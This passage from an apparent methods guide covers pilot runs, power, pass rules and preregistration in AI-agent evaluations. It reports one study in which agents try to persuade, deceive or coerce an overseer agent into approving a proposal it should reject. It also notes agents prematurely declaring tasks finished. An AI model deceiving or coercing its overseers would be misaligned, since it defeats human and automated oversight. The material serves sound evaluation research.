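The alternative is to choose the smallest effect worth detecting. Schiff and colleagues recommend basing it on theory and earlier work, and using the pilot only for the standard deviation. For agents, the choice often depends on what someone would do with the result. If a new memory system raises the cost of each task by 40%, a developer might not adopt it for less than a 5-point gain. But if a change makes an agent delete users' files more often, an increase of even a fraction of a point might matter. The team should choose the effect size before it sees any pilot scores.

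### Simulating the planned experiment

Simple formulas don't cover experiments with several models, scenarios and kinds of noise. Researchers can instead simulate data with a known effect, analyse it exactly as they plan to analyse the real data, and repeat this many times. The share of simulated experiments that detect the effect is the power.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a pilot to size its main run, which tested whether one agent can persuade, deceive or coerce another. In three of its five environments, an agent asks an overseer agent to approve a proposal that the overseer should reject. The pilot covered persuasion and coercion in only one of these environments, a review of data-protection compliance. It gave a baseline approval rate of 4.8% and estimates of how much approval varied between scenarios and between pairs of models.

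The researchers multiplied these estimates of spread by 1.5 because other environments might vary more. The estimates are standard deviations, so this multiplies the variances by 2.25. That is close to the factor of 2.1 for a pilot of 20 observations, although the reason is different. For deception, which the pilot hadn't tested, they used the coercion estimates.

They then simulated power at several levels of detail, for the full sample of conversations and for a filtered sample. The filtered sample kept only conversations where the agent attempted the assigned kind of influence and followed its other instructions. They assumed that 40% would remain after filtering.

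| Effect estimated | Smallest detectable effect, full sample | Smallest detectable effect, filtered sample |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of influence, averaged over three environments and all model pairs | 2 points | 3 points |
| One kind of influence in one environment | 4 to 7 points | 5 to 10 points |
| One pair of models in one environment | 13 to 25 points | 22 to 28 points, or none below 40 |

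The cells for single model pairs have less data and also need a stricter significance threshold. Testing each of the 216 cells at the 5% level would produce many false positives, so Smith and colleagues divided 5% by 216. At that level, a comparison needs about 2.6 times as many rollouts for the same power. The smallest filtered cells couldn't reach 80% power for any effect below 40 points, so the researchers based their conclusions about the filtered sample on the averages.

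The average effects were easily large enough to detect. Even coercion, the weakest of the three, raised approval by 5.7 points in the full sample. But the filtered effects of persuasion in the data-protection environment ranged from about −6 to +67 points across model pairs. The simulation didn't include this variation, so its estimate of 2 or 3 points applies to the average over the 18 pairs in the study, not to models in general.

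A simulation can expose a faulty analysis too. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) simulated experiments using variation between tasks fitted to earlier pilot and gate runs. When there was no real effect, the simplest version of its main analysis still found one about 20% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A version that left out one domain at a time reduced this to 7%. Running more rollouts would not have fixed the simplest version.

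### Rollouts that yield no data

A power calculation gives the number of usable observations a study needs, but agents don't always produce usable ones. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents complete ten psychology experiments in a web browser. Four models each did every experiment ten times. The researchers tested whether the answers showed patterns typical of people, such as learning from earlier rounds. They could not test 497 of the 1,560 observations (32%), counting each pattern in each session as one observation. In most of these cases, the session had ended early or the agent had given the same answer throughout.

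If a pilot suggests that 32% of rollouts will be unusable, a team that needs 385 usable rollouts per arm should plan to run about 566, but it should first try to fix the cause of the loss. In CogArena, for example, 191 of the 400 sessions failed a completion check because the agent declared the experiment finished before it was.

Extra rollouts also can't correct for one arm losing more of its data than another. One model produced enough data to measure in 96 of its 100 sessions and another in only 41. The second model's average score was 26.4 over all its sessions, which put it last, and 48.3 over the measurable ones, which put it third.

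Some of CogArena's tests were too small even in complete sessions, which the researchers could have calculated before running any. One test measures whether an agent prefers to save people who are obeying the law. Detecting a preference as strong as people's (68%, against 50% by chance) takes about 50 trials, but the experiment has six. With six independent trials, only six out of six is significant, and an agent with the human preference would achieve that about 10% of the time. Another test had four trials. Even four out of four has a 6% probability by chance, so the result could never be significant, and the researchers removed the test.

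Trials within a session may also depend on one another because agents fall into habits. If ρ is now the correlation between successive answers, n trials give about as much information as n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ) independent ones. In the most repetitive tenth of cases, ρ was at least 0.75, so 100 trials were equivalent to about 14 independent ones or fewer.

### Keeping pilot tasks out of the main run

A team that uses a pilot to make choices can inflate its final score by including the pilot's data. Suppose it tries ten prompts on 20 tasks, and every prompt has a 50% chance of success on every task. The best prompt will score about 67% on average, just by luck. If the team counts that prompt's 20 rollouts as part of a 100-task main run, the final score will be more than 3 points too high on average.

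Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, avoid this by using separate tasks for the pilot and the main run. Their method tests whether a person and an agent working together outperform both the person alone and the agent alone. Running every task all three ways is expensive, so the pilot helps decide which main-run tasks to repeat with only the person or only the agent. The pilot's estimate of the gain affects this plan but not the final result.

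In large samples, and under conditions that include an independent pilot, the method provably keeps the chance of a false claim within its limit even if the pilot is poor. A poor pilot only makes the final estimate less precise. In a simulation with a deliberately misleading pilot, the method made false claims 3.7% of the time, below the 5% limit.

Rerunning the pilot tasks from scratch removes the lucky outcomes, but new tasks are still better because the team may have fitted its prompt to details of the pilot tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, agents improved a program using one year's data, and the gains were two thirds smaller on a later year's data.

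A team can include pilot rollouts in the main analysis if it used them only for outcome-neutral checks and to estimate variance without comparing the arms. It should state this plan in advance and change nothing afterwards that affects the rollouts or their scores. Clinical researchers call this an internal pilot. If the pilot shaped the prompts, tasks or hypotheses, the team should leave those rollouts out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* instead kept the items from its exploratory runs in its main dataset. In such a case, repeating the analysis without those items would show whether the result depends on them.

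### When the budget is too small

The team can then apply a gate that needs no new rollouts. They work out how many usable rollouts they can afford, calculate the smallest effect detectable with that many, and compare it with the smallest effect worth detecting. If the detectable effect is larger, the main run should not start as planned.

For example, a team with the budget for 100 independent rollouts per arm can detect a difference of about 19 points from a 50% success rate. If it cares about a 10-point difference, the paired design described above would reduce the number of tasks it needs from 385 to about 150, which is still too many. It could also drop a third arm and spend the money on the other two, replace repeats with new tasks, or use a score that gives partial credit, provided that this score measures what the team cares about. Lowering the power to 50% would bring the required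 sample within budget, but the experiment would then miss a real 10-point difference half the time.

If no redesign works, the team should not run the experiment, because significant results from such a small experiment are misleading. With 40 independent rollouts per arm and a true difference of 10 points, the chance of a significant result is about 15%. The observed difference has to reach about 22 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction will be at least double the true effect.

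A run too small to compare agents can still reveal faults. In an early part of *Identical Runs, Different Results*, a few repetitions were enough to show that one agent's prompt cache failed with one of the models. A team looking for faults of this size can run a small study and report it as a search for faults, without claiming that one agent is better. The power gate applies to the comparison, and its threshold is the effect the team chose before the pilot. The number of rollouts the other gates need depends on their pass rules and is calculated separately.

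## Setting the pass rule and fixing it in advance

A team writing a pass rule has to choose what to measure, how many rollouts to measure it on, where to set the limit and what to do after a failure. If it makes any of these choices after seeing the results, it can easily reach the decision it wanted.

### Measurement quality and the effect itself

Registered Reports, a publishing format that the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, include outcome-neutral checks. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. The journal might then have to publish a null result from an experiment that couldn't have detected an effect. To reduce this risk, the plan includes criteria that the data must meet before anyone interprets the result. For example, scores must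 not all sit at the top or bottom of the scale, or a treatment with a known effect must produce that effect.

A positive control is a treatment with a known effect. In a study of whether a memory system helps an agent, researchers could give the agent perfect notes written by hand. If perfect notes don't raise its score, the tasks don't depend on memory, and no memory system could have helped. The control shows whether the experiment can detect an effect without showing whether the system under study has one. *ERRAND*'s thresholds are also outcome-neutral, because they apply to runs that use none of the methods being compared.

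Other gates measure the effect itself. A team might try a new method on a few tasks and go on to the main run only if the method seems to help. This is a reasonable way to choose between ideas, but it favours lucky results.

Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a rule of this kind in *TRACE*, where they added a control that slows a simulated person-following robot when a collision seems likely. In one experiment, they replaced the simulator's perfect detection of people with an ordinary detector, so they had to choose a new threshold for the estimated risk at which the robot slows down. They tried three settings on one of five trained versions of the robot's policy. Their rule, fixed beforehand, was to choose the setting with the lowest collision rate on 281 held-out episodes, provided that it cut the collision rate by at least 1.5 percentage points and lowered the success rate by no more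 than 0.5 points. One setting reduced the collision rate from 12.1% to 10.3% and met both conditions, so they then tested it on the other four versions.

A setting with no effect could have passed this test. When Lyu and colleagues evaluated the same policy twice, the two evaluations disagreed on whether an episode ended in a collision 9% to 10% of the time. Over 281 episodes, the difference in collision rate between two such evaluations therefore has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A setting with no effect would appear to cut collisions by at least 1.5 points about one time in five. With three settings to choose from, the chance that at least one would appear to do this is roughly 40%, ignoring the condition on success.

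On the full set of 1,380 episodes, the collision rate fell by 2.4 points for the version used to choose the setting, but by an average of only 0.8 points for the other four. Lyu and colleagues then reran the comparison with both arms running at the same time. The average reduction across all five versions shrank from 1.1 points to 0.2, and collisions rose by 0.7 points for the version used to choose the setting. They attribute the shrinkage to drift between evaluations, because they had originally run the treated arm after the untreated one. Selection probably contributed too, since the version used to choose the setting accounts for about 70% of the shrinkage. Their main result, which uses the simulator's own detection, held up when retested the same way, with a reduction of 3.8 points.

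Suppose a new prompt raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 55%, and a team tests it in a pilot with 50 rollouts per arm. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points. The team continues only if the pilot shows a gain of at least 10 points, which happens about 34% of the time. In the pilots that pass, the average gain is about 16 points, more than three times the true gain. If the team then adds 150 rollouts per arm and pools them with the pilot, its final estimate will average about 8 points instead of 5. Leaving the pilot rollouts out of the estimate removes this bias.

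Lyu and colleagues took a similar precaution in another experiment. They used half of the episodes to choose a training setting and reported the result for the other half separately. The improvement in success rate was clear across all episodes but only borderline on the half not used for the choice.

Even a check on the untreated arm can bias the result if the team reuses the check's rollouts in the experiment. Suppose an agent solves every task half the time, and the team keeps only the tasks the agent failed in the pilot, to leave room for improvement. If the pilot rollouts serve as the control arm, the control scores 0%, and a treatment with no effect will appear to raise the success rate to 50%. Rerunning the control arm on the chosen tasks solves the problem.

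### How often a gate is wrong

A gate that relies on a sample of rollouts can give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose a team wants to know how often its harness produces a rollout that the grader can't score. It considers a failure rate of 5% acceptable and 20% unacceptable. It runs 30 rollouts and allows at most three failures. If the rollouts are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing is

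P(pass) = Σ C(30, k) pᵏ (1−p)³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts out of 30. An instrument that fails 5% of the time passes about 94% of the time, so the gate wrongly stops 6% of such instruments. An instrument that fails 20% of the time still passes about 12% of the time.

The limit of three failures in 30 is 10%, and a team could apply the same percentage to a smaller or larger pilot.

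| Rollouts | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if 5% truly fail | Chance of passing if 20% truly fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 38% |
| 20 | 2 | 92% | 21% |
| 30 | 3 | 94% | 12% |
| 50 | 5 | 96% | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% | 0.6% |

A pass rule of "at most 10% failures" also needs to specify the number of rollouts, because it passes more than a third of the bad instruments with 10 rollouts and almost none with 100.

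A stricter limit requires no extra rollouts but stops more sound instruments. If the team allows two failures in 30 instead of three, the chance of passing falls from 12% to 4% for the bad instrument and from 94% to 81% for the good one. A team that can easily investigate a false stop should prefer the stricter limit.

Applying a limit to each arm separately also causes more false stops. If an experiment has four arms, each with a true failure rate of 5%, the chance that all four have at most three failures in 30 rollouts is 78%. With 100 rollouts per arm and 10 failures allowed, the chance is about 95%. Gates with many conditions also cause more false stops, since a sound instrument has to pass every condition.

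The result of a pilot should also come with a confidence limit. If none of 30 rollouts fails, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 9.5%, using the same method as for planted defects. If three fail, the upper limit is about 24%, so an instrument can meet a threshold of 10% observed failures while its true failure rate is more than twice as high.

Repeated tries make false passes more likely. Suppose the instrument that fails 20% of the time doesn't pass, and the team reruns the pilot without repairing anything. The chance of at least one pass in three independent tries is 1 − 0.877³, or about 32%. A team may do this without intending to cheat, for example because it assumes the provider had a temporary problem during the first pilot.

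A pass rule can allow retries if the team sets their number in advance. With up to three tries and at most two failures allowed in each, the bad instrument passes about 13% of the time, nearly the same as with one try and at most three failures. The good instrument passes more than 99% of the time. The retries reduce false stops, and the stricter failure limit reduces false passes.

### Go, amend and stop

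Clinical researchers often divide the possible results of a pilot trial into "go", "amend" and "stop" bands, and many colour them green, amber and red. For example, a team that aims to recruit 40 patients for a pilot might start the main trial as planned if the pilot recruits at least 32, change the recruitment plan first if it recruits 20 to 31, and cancel the main trial if it recruits fewer than 20.

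A single limit treats four failures in 30 the same as 25 failures in 30, although they call for different responses. Four failures may come from one formatting error that takes ten minutes to fix, while 25 may mean that the agent can't use the harness at all. This table shows how often an instrument would fall into each band if up to three failures in 30 meant go, four to eight meant amend, and nine or more meant stop.

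| True failure rate | Go | Amend | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 12% | 75% | 13% |
| 30% | 1% | 42% | 57% |
| 40% | under 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

The bands mostly protect promising experiments. Almost no instrument with a 10% failure rate ends up in the stop band, and three quarters of those with a 20% rate get a repair. But the amend band helps only if the team repairs something. If the team reruns the pilot unchanged after every "amend", the instrument with a 20% failure rate still passes within three tries about 28% of the time, compared with 32% under a single limit.

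The team should therefore write down what an amendment requires. A complete rule might read: "Run 30 development tasks. Count a rollout as a failure if it crashes or the grader can't score it. Start the main run after 0 to 3 failures. After 4 to 8, identify the cause, repair it, record the change and run 30 new rollouts. Do this at most once. In every other case, stop." If crashes didn't count, a team could reach its target by excluding the rollouts that went wrong.

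### The gate in *Signed but Not Safe*

*Signed but Not Safe* has one of the most fully documented gates in research on agents. The study compares ways for one agent to pass a user's requirements to others. In some arms, the first agent writes free text or structured data. In others, it writes a manifest, which quotes each requirement from the user's request and pairs it with a condition that software can check. Some arms also use software or a language model to check the final decision.

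The study's preregistration, a plan fixed before any model calls, requires a pilot to meet five conditions before the main run can start. The last column of this table is inferred from the study's design.

| Condition | Requirement | What a failure would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | At most 10% of final answers in the wrong format overall, and at most 25% in any arm | Formatting errors would look like differences between methods |
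| I2 | At most 10% unreadable outputs or empty manifests from the first agent in any arm | The arm would not deliver the requirements it was meant to deliver |
| I3 | At most 10% unreadable verdicts from the model that checks decisions | The checker would seem to miss bad decisions |
| I4 | Consistent cost records for every rollout | Cost comparisons would be wrong |
| I5 | No integrity failures | The records could not be trusted |

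The pilot used six development tasks about managing facilities. The main run's 48 tasks dealt with computer access, finance and supplier approval, so the pilot left them all unused. The researchers ran the check without the correct answers and calculated no effects, so they couldn't see which arm was better. If the pilot failed, they had to stop and write a new version of the preregistration.

The first pilot failed, with 67% of the first agent's outputs and all of the checking model's verdicts unreadable in the two arms with structured data. The model being tested, Qwen3-8B, had produced valid answers but put each one inside an extra layer labelled with the name of the format, copying how the worked example in its prompt labelled its samples.

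Without the gate, this fault would have produced a false result in favour of the researchers' own method. The study counts an unreadable verdict as no objection, so the checking model would have appeared to miss every bad decision. After the repair, the checking model objected to 59% of the bad decisions in the main run's planned comparison, while the software check caught 79%.

The researchers' amendment made the software remove the extra layer and added one sentence about format to every arm's prompt, but left the hypotheses and scoring unchanged. They also applied the new reading rule to the stored outputs of the failed pilot, which needed no new rollouts, and recovered all 58 verdicts and all 12 outputs from the first agent. This is strong evidence that they had found the cause and weren't just trying again. In the second pilot, the failure rates for I1, I2 and I3 were zero. On 20 October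 2026 they froze the last plan before any model call, and on 21 October they set the size of the main run, so the failure and repair took about a day.

The main run confirmed the second pilot's result. It had no final answers in the wrong format, and the arms with manifests lost only one task in 48 because the first agent produced nothing usable.

The pilot's speed also determined the size of the study, which had to fit the 20-hour limit. The preregistration listed several progressively smaller versions of the main run, and the pilot was fast enough for the largest, with six arms, five conditions and 48 tasks, or 1,440 rollouts. A team can't tell from speed which method is winning, and writing the list in advance prevents it from dropping an arm that looks inconvenient.

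A similar rule applied to one of the analyses. The comparison between the software check and the checking model would count as a formal test only if there were at least 60 bad decisions to compare, regardless of which check performed better. Qwen3-8B made 61, so the test went ahead. Two later models made 4 and 11, so the researchers only described those results.

#### Where the gate was weak

Six tasks are too few to enforce a 10% limit. The first agent reads the same request in all five conditions, and the software reuses its answer whenever the prompt is identical, so each arm of the pilot can have produced at most six different outputs from that agent. An arm that truly failed on 20% of tasks would still pass all six 26% of the time, and a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%. The gate was good at detecting a fault that affected most outputs, as it did in the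 first pilot.

The limit on format failures is also loose. The pilot would pass even if one arm failed on 25% of its final answers and the others on none, although the study was designed to detect differences of about 12 points. Many format failures would also make an arm look safer than it is, because the main safety measure counts how often an arm commits to a decision that breaks a requirement, and an unreadable answer isn't a commitment. A limit on the difference between arms would have addressed this directly. There were no format failures, so the loose limit did no harm.

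The gate's most serious gap was that the researchers later added two models from other developers, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, without running a pilot for either. The first agent always produced a usable manifest with gemma-4-12b. With gpt-oss-20b, it failed to produce one on 8 of 36 tasks (22.2%), more than twice the 10% limit. The researchers report that gpt-oss-20b would have failed the gate.

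These failures distorted the comparison. Under normal conditions, gpt-oss-20b made a correct decision on 97.2% of tasks with structured data but only 63.9% with manifests. Up to two thirds of that gap could come from the eight tasks without a usable manifest. In three, the model used a variant of a format marker that the reading rule didn't cover, which resembles the fault in the first Qwen3-8B pilot. In the other five, the software rejected every item on the list, which may be a real weakness of the method. The researchers were right to leave the rule unchanged after seeing the results, but this left the known fault in the data.

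A pilot for gpt-oss-20b would probably have revealed the problem, but at the same failure rate, a six-task pilot would have had a 22% chance of showing no failures. A pass rule should specify which models, prompts and software versions it covers, so that adding a model automatically triggers a new pilot.

### Freezing the rule

A rule fixed in advance is more convincing if other people can verify that nobody changed it. Researchers can record a hash of each file in the protocol, the code and the tasks. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes, so anyone can later recompute the hashes to check that the files are the same. A hash can't show when a file was created, so the team also needs to deposit the hashes somewhere it can't backdate them, such as a public registry.

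The first version of the preregistration for *Signed but Not Safe*, dated 17 October 2026, covered 46 files. The researchers later made eleven amendments and hashed each one before the runs or analysis it governed. Only the first two amendments came before any model calls, and from the fourth onwards the researchers already knew the results for Qwen3-8B. They disclose this in the paper, which is important because a hash can prove that a plan came before a particular run, but not that the people who wrote it knew nothing relevant.

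The researchers also disclosed changes to their choice of second model. They originally planned to use Llama-3.1-8B, postponed it, restored it, then replaced it with gpt-oss-20b before calling either, because Llama had been unstable in their other studies. A reader may still question the replacement but can see that results from the two models didn't influence it.

Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, labelled their changes in more detail. They study software that decides which results of an automated scientific analysis are safe to release. Before the main evaluation, they fixed and hashed the scenarios, methods, measures and main comparisons. Their log lists twelve later changes, including four marked "observed", made after they had seen how the system behaved on development or calibration data, and four marked "post hoc", made after they had seen results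 from the main evaluation.

A repair can satisfy a pilot without making the instrument useful, as one of the observed changes shows. In one arm, a language model reviewer had to approve each result before release. In the development pilot, it answered "uncertain" whenever an optional check hadn't run, so that arm released nothing. The researchers had allowed themselves one revision of the prompt, on development data only, and used it to explain that optional checks weren't required. In the main study, the reviewer approved all 846 results it saw, including 132 that were wrong. The paper explains that the prompt tells the reviewer to approve the kind of result that reaches it, and it makes no safety claim for the reviewer. The pilot needed some results that the reviewer should reject, as does a pilot of any LLM judge.

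The researchers also added two commercial models after seeing the results for the original ones. They wrote a new protocol, ran 54 development episodes as a pilot, and then ran 360 evaluation episodes. The pilot cost about $0.12 and the evaluation $1.19, so they can't have run the pilot to save on model fees. They kept the new results separate from the planned study and based no conclusion on them. This is a sensible way to handle a late addition, because readers can ignore it without losing any of the original evidence.

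The most instructive change was to a control arm. Acharya and colleagues wanted to know whether checking the results that seem most risky is better than checking the same number at random. Their risk-guided method ran 248 optional checks and released no wrong results. Because of a mistake in its specification, their first random control ran only 139 checks. It released 14 wrong results, but the unequal number of checks means this isn't strong evidence for choosing by risk.

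The corrected control had to run between 211 and 285 checks, within 15% of the target. This condition is outcome-neutral because you can't tell from the number of checks how many wrong results the control released. The control ran 251 checks and released three wrong results.

While the corrected run was in progress, the researchers set a rule for interpreting it. They would claim an advantage for the risk-guided method only if the random control released at least one wrong result and the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely below zero. The random control released three wrong results and the risk-guided method released none, but the interval ran from −6.3 percentage points to exactly zero, so they reported that they had not shown an advantage.

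The researchers should ideally have fixed this rule before the run started, because people can learn something from a run in progress without calculating its results, such as by seeing an unusual number of errors in a log. They state that nobody had computed or inspected any outcome when they set the rule. Readers have to take their word for this, since a hash can't record what people looked at. But the rule led them to give up a favourable conclusion, which makes it less likely that they wrote the rule to fit the data.

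## What a pass, a failed check and a stop allow one to conclude

Acharya and colleagues reported that they had not shown an advantage for checking the riskiest results, which is a weaker claim than that there was no advantage. An experiment can show the same zero difference because the instrument was broken, because there was no difference large enough to find, or because the study could not have settled the question either way.

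| Result | What happened | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument failed | A known fault made the scores wrong | Nothing about the agents until someone corrects the scores or repeats the runs |
| The instrument worked and found nothing | The controls passed and the effect did not appear | An effect of the size the study could detect is unlikely under the conditions tested |
| The study could not tell | A control failed for unclear reasons, or there was too little relevant data | Only what happened in these particular runs |

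To avoid confusing these results, *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into programs, checked whether the run had gone as planned before asking whether it supported the hypothesis, because a corrupted run can produce numbers that look like a null result. The study also specified in advance which sentences could be written under each outcome.

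*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has a similar rule with three outcomes. The hypothesis can pass, or it can receive a "clean negative", which requires that the instrument responds and the predictions fail by more than a stated amount of noise. Otherwise, the researchers must name the check that prevented a conclusion and say what would remove the obstacle.

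### When the instrument failed

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* describes a serious grading fault in a study that used TAU-bench. The benchmark's scoring code finds the correct final database by replaying a reference solution in the database the agent used, and never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which reads the score immediately. But the study's harness scored each conversation again after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

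The recorded success rate over 4,320 conversations was 94.3%. When the researcher replayed the agents' stored actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, although its original lead had been within the margin of error.

The original scores therefore supported no conclusion about the agents, but the rollouts were still usable. Two checks support the corrected scores. The faulty code had not affected 137 conversations that ended at the step limit, and the replay gave them all the same results as before. The replay also reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses exactly.

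A failed check doesn't always mean bad data. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, one check allowed only a single attempt at each run, but the researchers had to repeat three runs after a timeout in a local program that verifies stored files. All 320 samples were valid, but the paper still reports the check as failed. This is right, because readers can then judge for themselves whether the failure was harmless.

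A team whose check fails may also be able to find another measure that makes the result look like a pass. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) tests whether language models give repeatable readings when researchers use them as observers through shared online services. In all three campaigns, the software ran almost perfectly but the readings failed the repeatability threshold. In one case, the researchers could have reported 98.6% agreement by comparing pairs of answers instead of using the planned measure. They kept the planned measure and threshold and counted two unreadable answers as failures. The failed check shows that these readings were too unstable for the intended use.

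### When the instrument worked and found nothing

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a coding benchmark can safely grade solutions without internet access, and reports examples of several kinds of result. Cutting the connection stops agents from downloading the official fix, but it may also make a good solution fail because the grader can't download a software package it needs.

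The main study by Ding and colleagues used SWE-bench Pro and tested the hypothesis that its offline option rejects at least 3% of the patches (sets of code changes) that the official grader had accepted. Their decision rules, which they call gates, determine what to conclude from the study, not whether to start it. A complete and valid result below the thresholds is a "KILL", meaning the hypothesis is not supported. If the controls fail, the result is "INCONCLUSIVE".

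The experiment sampled 120 tasks and up to four accepted patches for each. Every patch ran three times with the necessary packages supplied, three times offline, and three times offline with its own packages restored. As controls, the reference solution had to pass and an empty patch had to fail. Of 312 patches, 281 gave usable comparisons, above the required 200. The offline option rejected none of the 281, so the result was a KILL.

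The count of 281 is misleading, however, because the offline option changed the set-up for only 59 patches, all written in Go and spread over 25 tasks. If those 59 are independent, the 95% upper limit on their rejection rate is 4.95%, so a 3% rate is still possible. Ruling that out would take 99 independent Go patches without a rejection. Patches for the same task may also fail together. If the 25 tasks are the independent units, the 95% upper limit on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.3%.

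The evidence against the original hypothesis, which was about all accepted patches, is stronger. Three percent of 281 is about eight patches, and all eight would have to be among the 59 Go patches, so about one in seven of those would be at risk. The chance of seeing no rejections would then be about 1 in 9,000, or 2% if patches for the same task always fail together. This calculation ignores the weights in the study's own analysis. The result still depends on the 31 patches that gave no usable comparison. Eleven of these didn't pass even with packages supplied, and counting them as losses raises the weighted rate to 3.9%.

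The team could have found the problem before the run by counting how many patches the offline option would affect. Even if all 91 Go tasks in the pool had been usable and free of rejections, the limit on the share of tasks would have been 3.24%.

A null result also means little if the test could hardly have come out differently. In a second study, Ding and colleagues re-examined the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses test scores to compare the new versions. They reran 1,929 recorded evaluations six times each to see whether random variation would change which version was best. Only two evaluations varied, and the best version stayed the same. But the researchers already knew that this version led the runner-up by 13 tasks. The study shows that this lead was safe, but not whether a narrower one would be.

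To claim there is no meaningful effect, a team has to set a margin in advance and show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. *Signed but Not Safe* reports that its manifests may not have reduced usefulness, but that the data did not establish this within the preregistered margin.

### When the study could not tell

Ding and colleagues then extended the main study to the 63 remaining Go tasks. They required the reference solution to pass every run with packages supplied, but it failed one of three runs on one task. They neither dropped the task nor repeated the run, so the whole extension was inconclusive.

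Two of the 59 usable tasks had an accepted patch that failed at least one offline run, and one of these was the task with the failed control. The same crash appeared in both offline failures and in the failed control, so the offline option can't be its only cause. The data don't show whether the option makes the crash more likely. It would therefore be wrong to report two rejections in 59 tasks as the offline option's error rate or to dismiss both as random crashes.

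The control rule was also very strict, requiring the reference solution to succeed in all 177 of its runs on the usable tasks. If one run in 250 crashes at random, the chance of at least one crash in 177 runs is about 51%. Ding and colleagues recommend running the reference solution several times before the experiment and excluding tasks where it crashes. This would have taken few runs compared with the extension's 3,237, though the results would then apply only to stable tasks.

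An earlier stage of the project used 11 Go tasks chosen because their reference solutions change a package version. The researchers built the offline grader's package store from these reference solutions. All 11 reference solutions passed. Of 15 other accepted patches, six failed every run with this store and passed every run once the researchers added the packages those patches needed.

This result shows that a grader can accept the reference solution and still reject other accepted solutions. It doesn't show that this happens 40% of the time, because the researchers chose the tasks where it was most likely. Only one of the 120 tasks in the main study had such a reference solution, and it showed no losses. Estimating how often the error occurs requires a representative sample.

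### What a stop saves and what it loses

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* describes an experiment on whether the language of a simulated customer affects an agent. After 120 pilot episodes without a collapse, the researcher dropped an arm that would have tested a second agent, from a different vendor. A collapse means at least five replies in a row with no more than two tokens each and no tool call.

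The remaining agent completed 1,200 conversations on airline tasks. It collapsed in 9.67% of those with an English-speaking customer and 4.33% of those with a Chinese-speaking one. On retail tasks, the collapse rate had been higher in Chinese (13.15%) than in English (6.48%). Despite the stop, these results are enough to rule out a general claim that Chinese makes the agent more likely to collapse.

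The pilot saved about 1,200 further conversations that would probably have revealed little about collapses. Suppose the second agent's true collapse rate was 2.5% in one language, about the highest rate compatible with the pilot, and half that in the other. With 600 conversations in each language, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference.

The stop meant that the project lost its independent test. Only one agent in the project collapsed often enough to show the effect, and all the agents ran through a single provider. The stop supports the conclusion that the second agent rarely collapses on these tasks, but it doesn't show that agents from other vendors are unaffected by language. The dropped arm could also still have measured whether language changed the second agent's success rate.

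Dropping the arm was reasonable, but the researcher could have used some of the conversations this saved to look for a replacement agent. A pilot of 30 conversations has a 96% chance of finding at least one collapse in an agent that collapses in 10% of conversations. Screening five agents from other vendors this way would take 150 conversations, an eighth of the number the dropped arm needed. Any result would then apply only to agents that collapse, as the original finding does.

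### When a pass misleads

A pass justifies starting the main run, but it rules out only the faults the checks could have detected. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. Their benchmark has agents download trade records from an unreliable simulated service. They wanted to know whether agents do worse when faults become more frequent during a task than when the same average number of faults is spread evenly.

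A simulation showed that 20 pairs of runs per model would give 99.8% power to detect a large effect. The experiment found an average difference of zero for all three models. But retries carried no penalty and the harness handled most of the work, so a model could affect its score only by skipping a page after a fault. No model did this in any of the 120 runs. The simulation had assumed that a fragile agent would score lower, but this instrument gave it almost no way to do so. Zhang and colleagues write that the power figure "certifies the statistical test" but provides no information about the instrument.

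It is worth running a few simple scripts before the experiment, such as one that always retries and one that always skips. If the scripts get the same score, the choice between retrying and skipping doesn't affect the score. A small pilot with real models is also necessary, because scripts can't reveal that real models never skip.

Scripts can also expose false positives. In a later version of the experiment, each agent had a limited number of requests, and the rising faults appeared to hurt all three models. A script that used no language model and always retried lost 9.6 percentage points, more than any of the models. Most of the apparent weakness therefore came from the request limit, because retries used up requests that the agent needed for other pages.

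Zhang and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with the set-up and grader named in their preregistration. One model, GPT-5, scored 0.011 lower when faults increased (p = 0.034), which counted as confirmation under their rule. The difference disappeared when they compared the same submissions with the true records. The preregistered grader rates the format of a submission and its log, and an invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. Fixing a rule in advance can therefore commit a team to a bad grader, even though it prevents them from choosing a convenient one later.

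#### A run that met every accuracy criterion

Researchers can protect themselves with controls that can overrule a favourable result. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plan and run a physics experiment. The agents derived a rule for predicting how microscopic defects in a diamond respond to sequences of microwave pulses. They used ten calibration settings to predict four other responses, and fixed ten accuracy criteria before taking the measurements.

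The first run met all ten criteria but failed a control that shifted the phase of every pulse by the same amount, which should have left the signal unchanged. The signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning and then jumped by another 2.9% when someone switched on the room lights. Two programs took turns collecting the data, so they sampled the drifting signal at different times, and readings that should have been equal were not. As a result, nobody could be sure that the agreement with the prediction was genuine.

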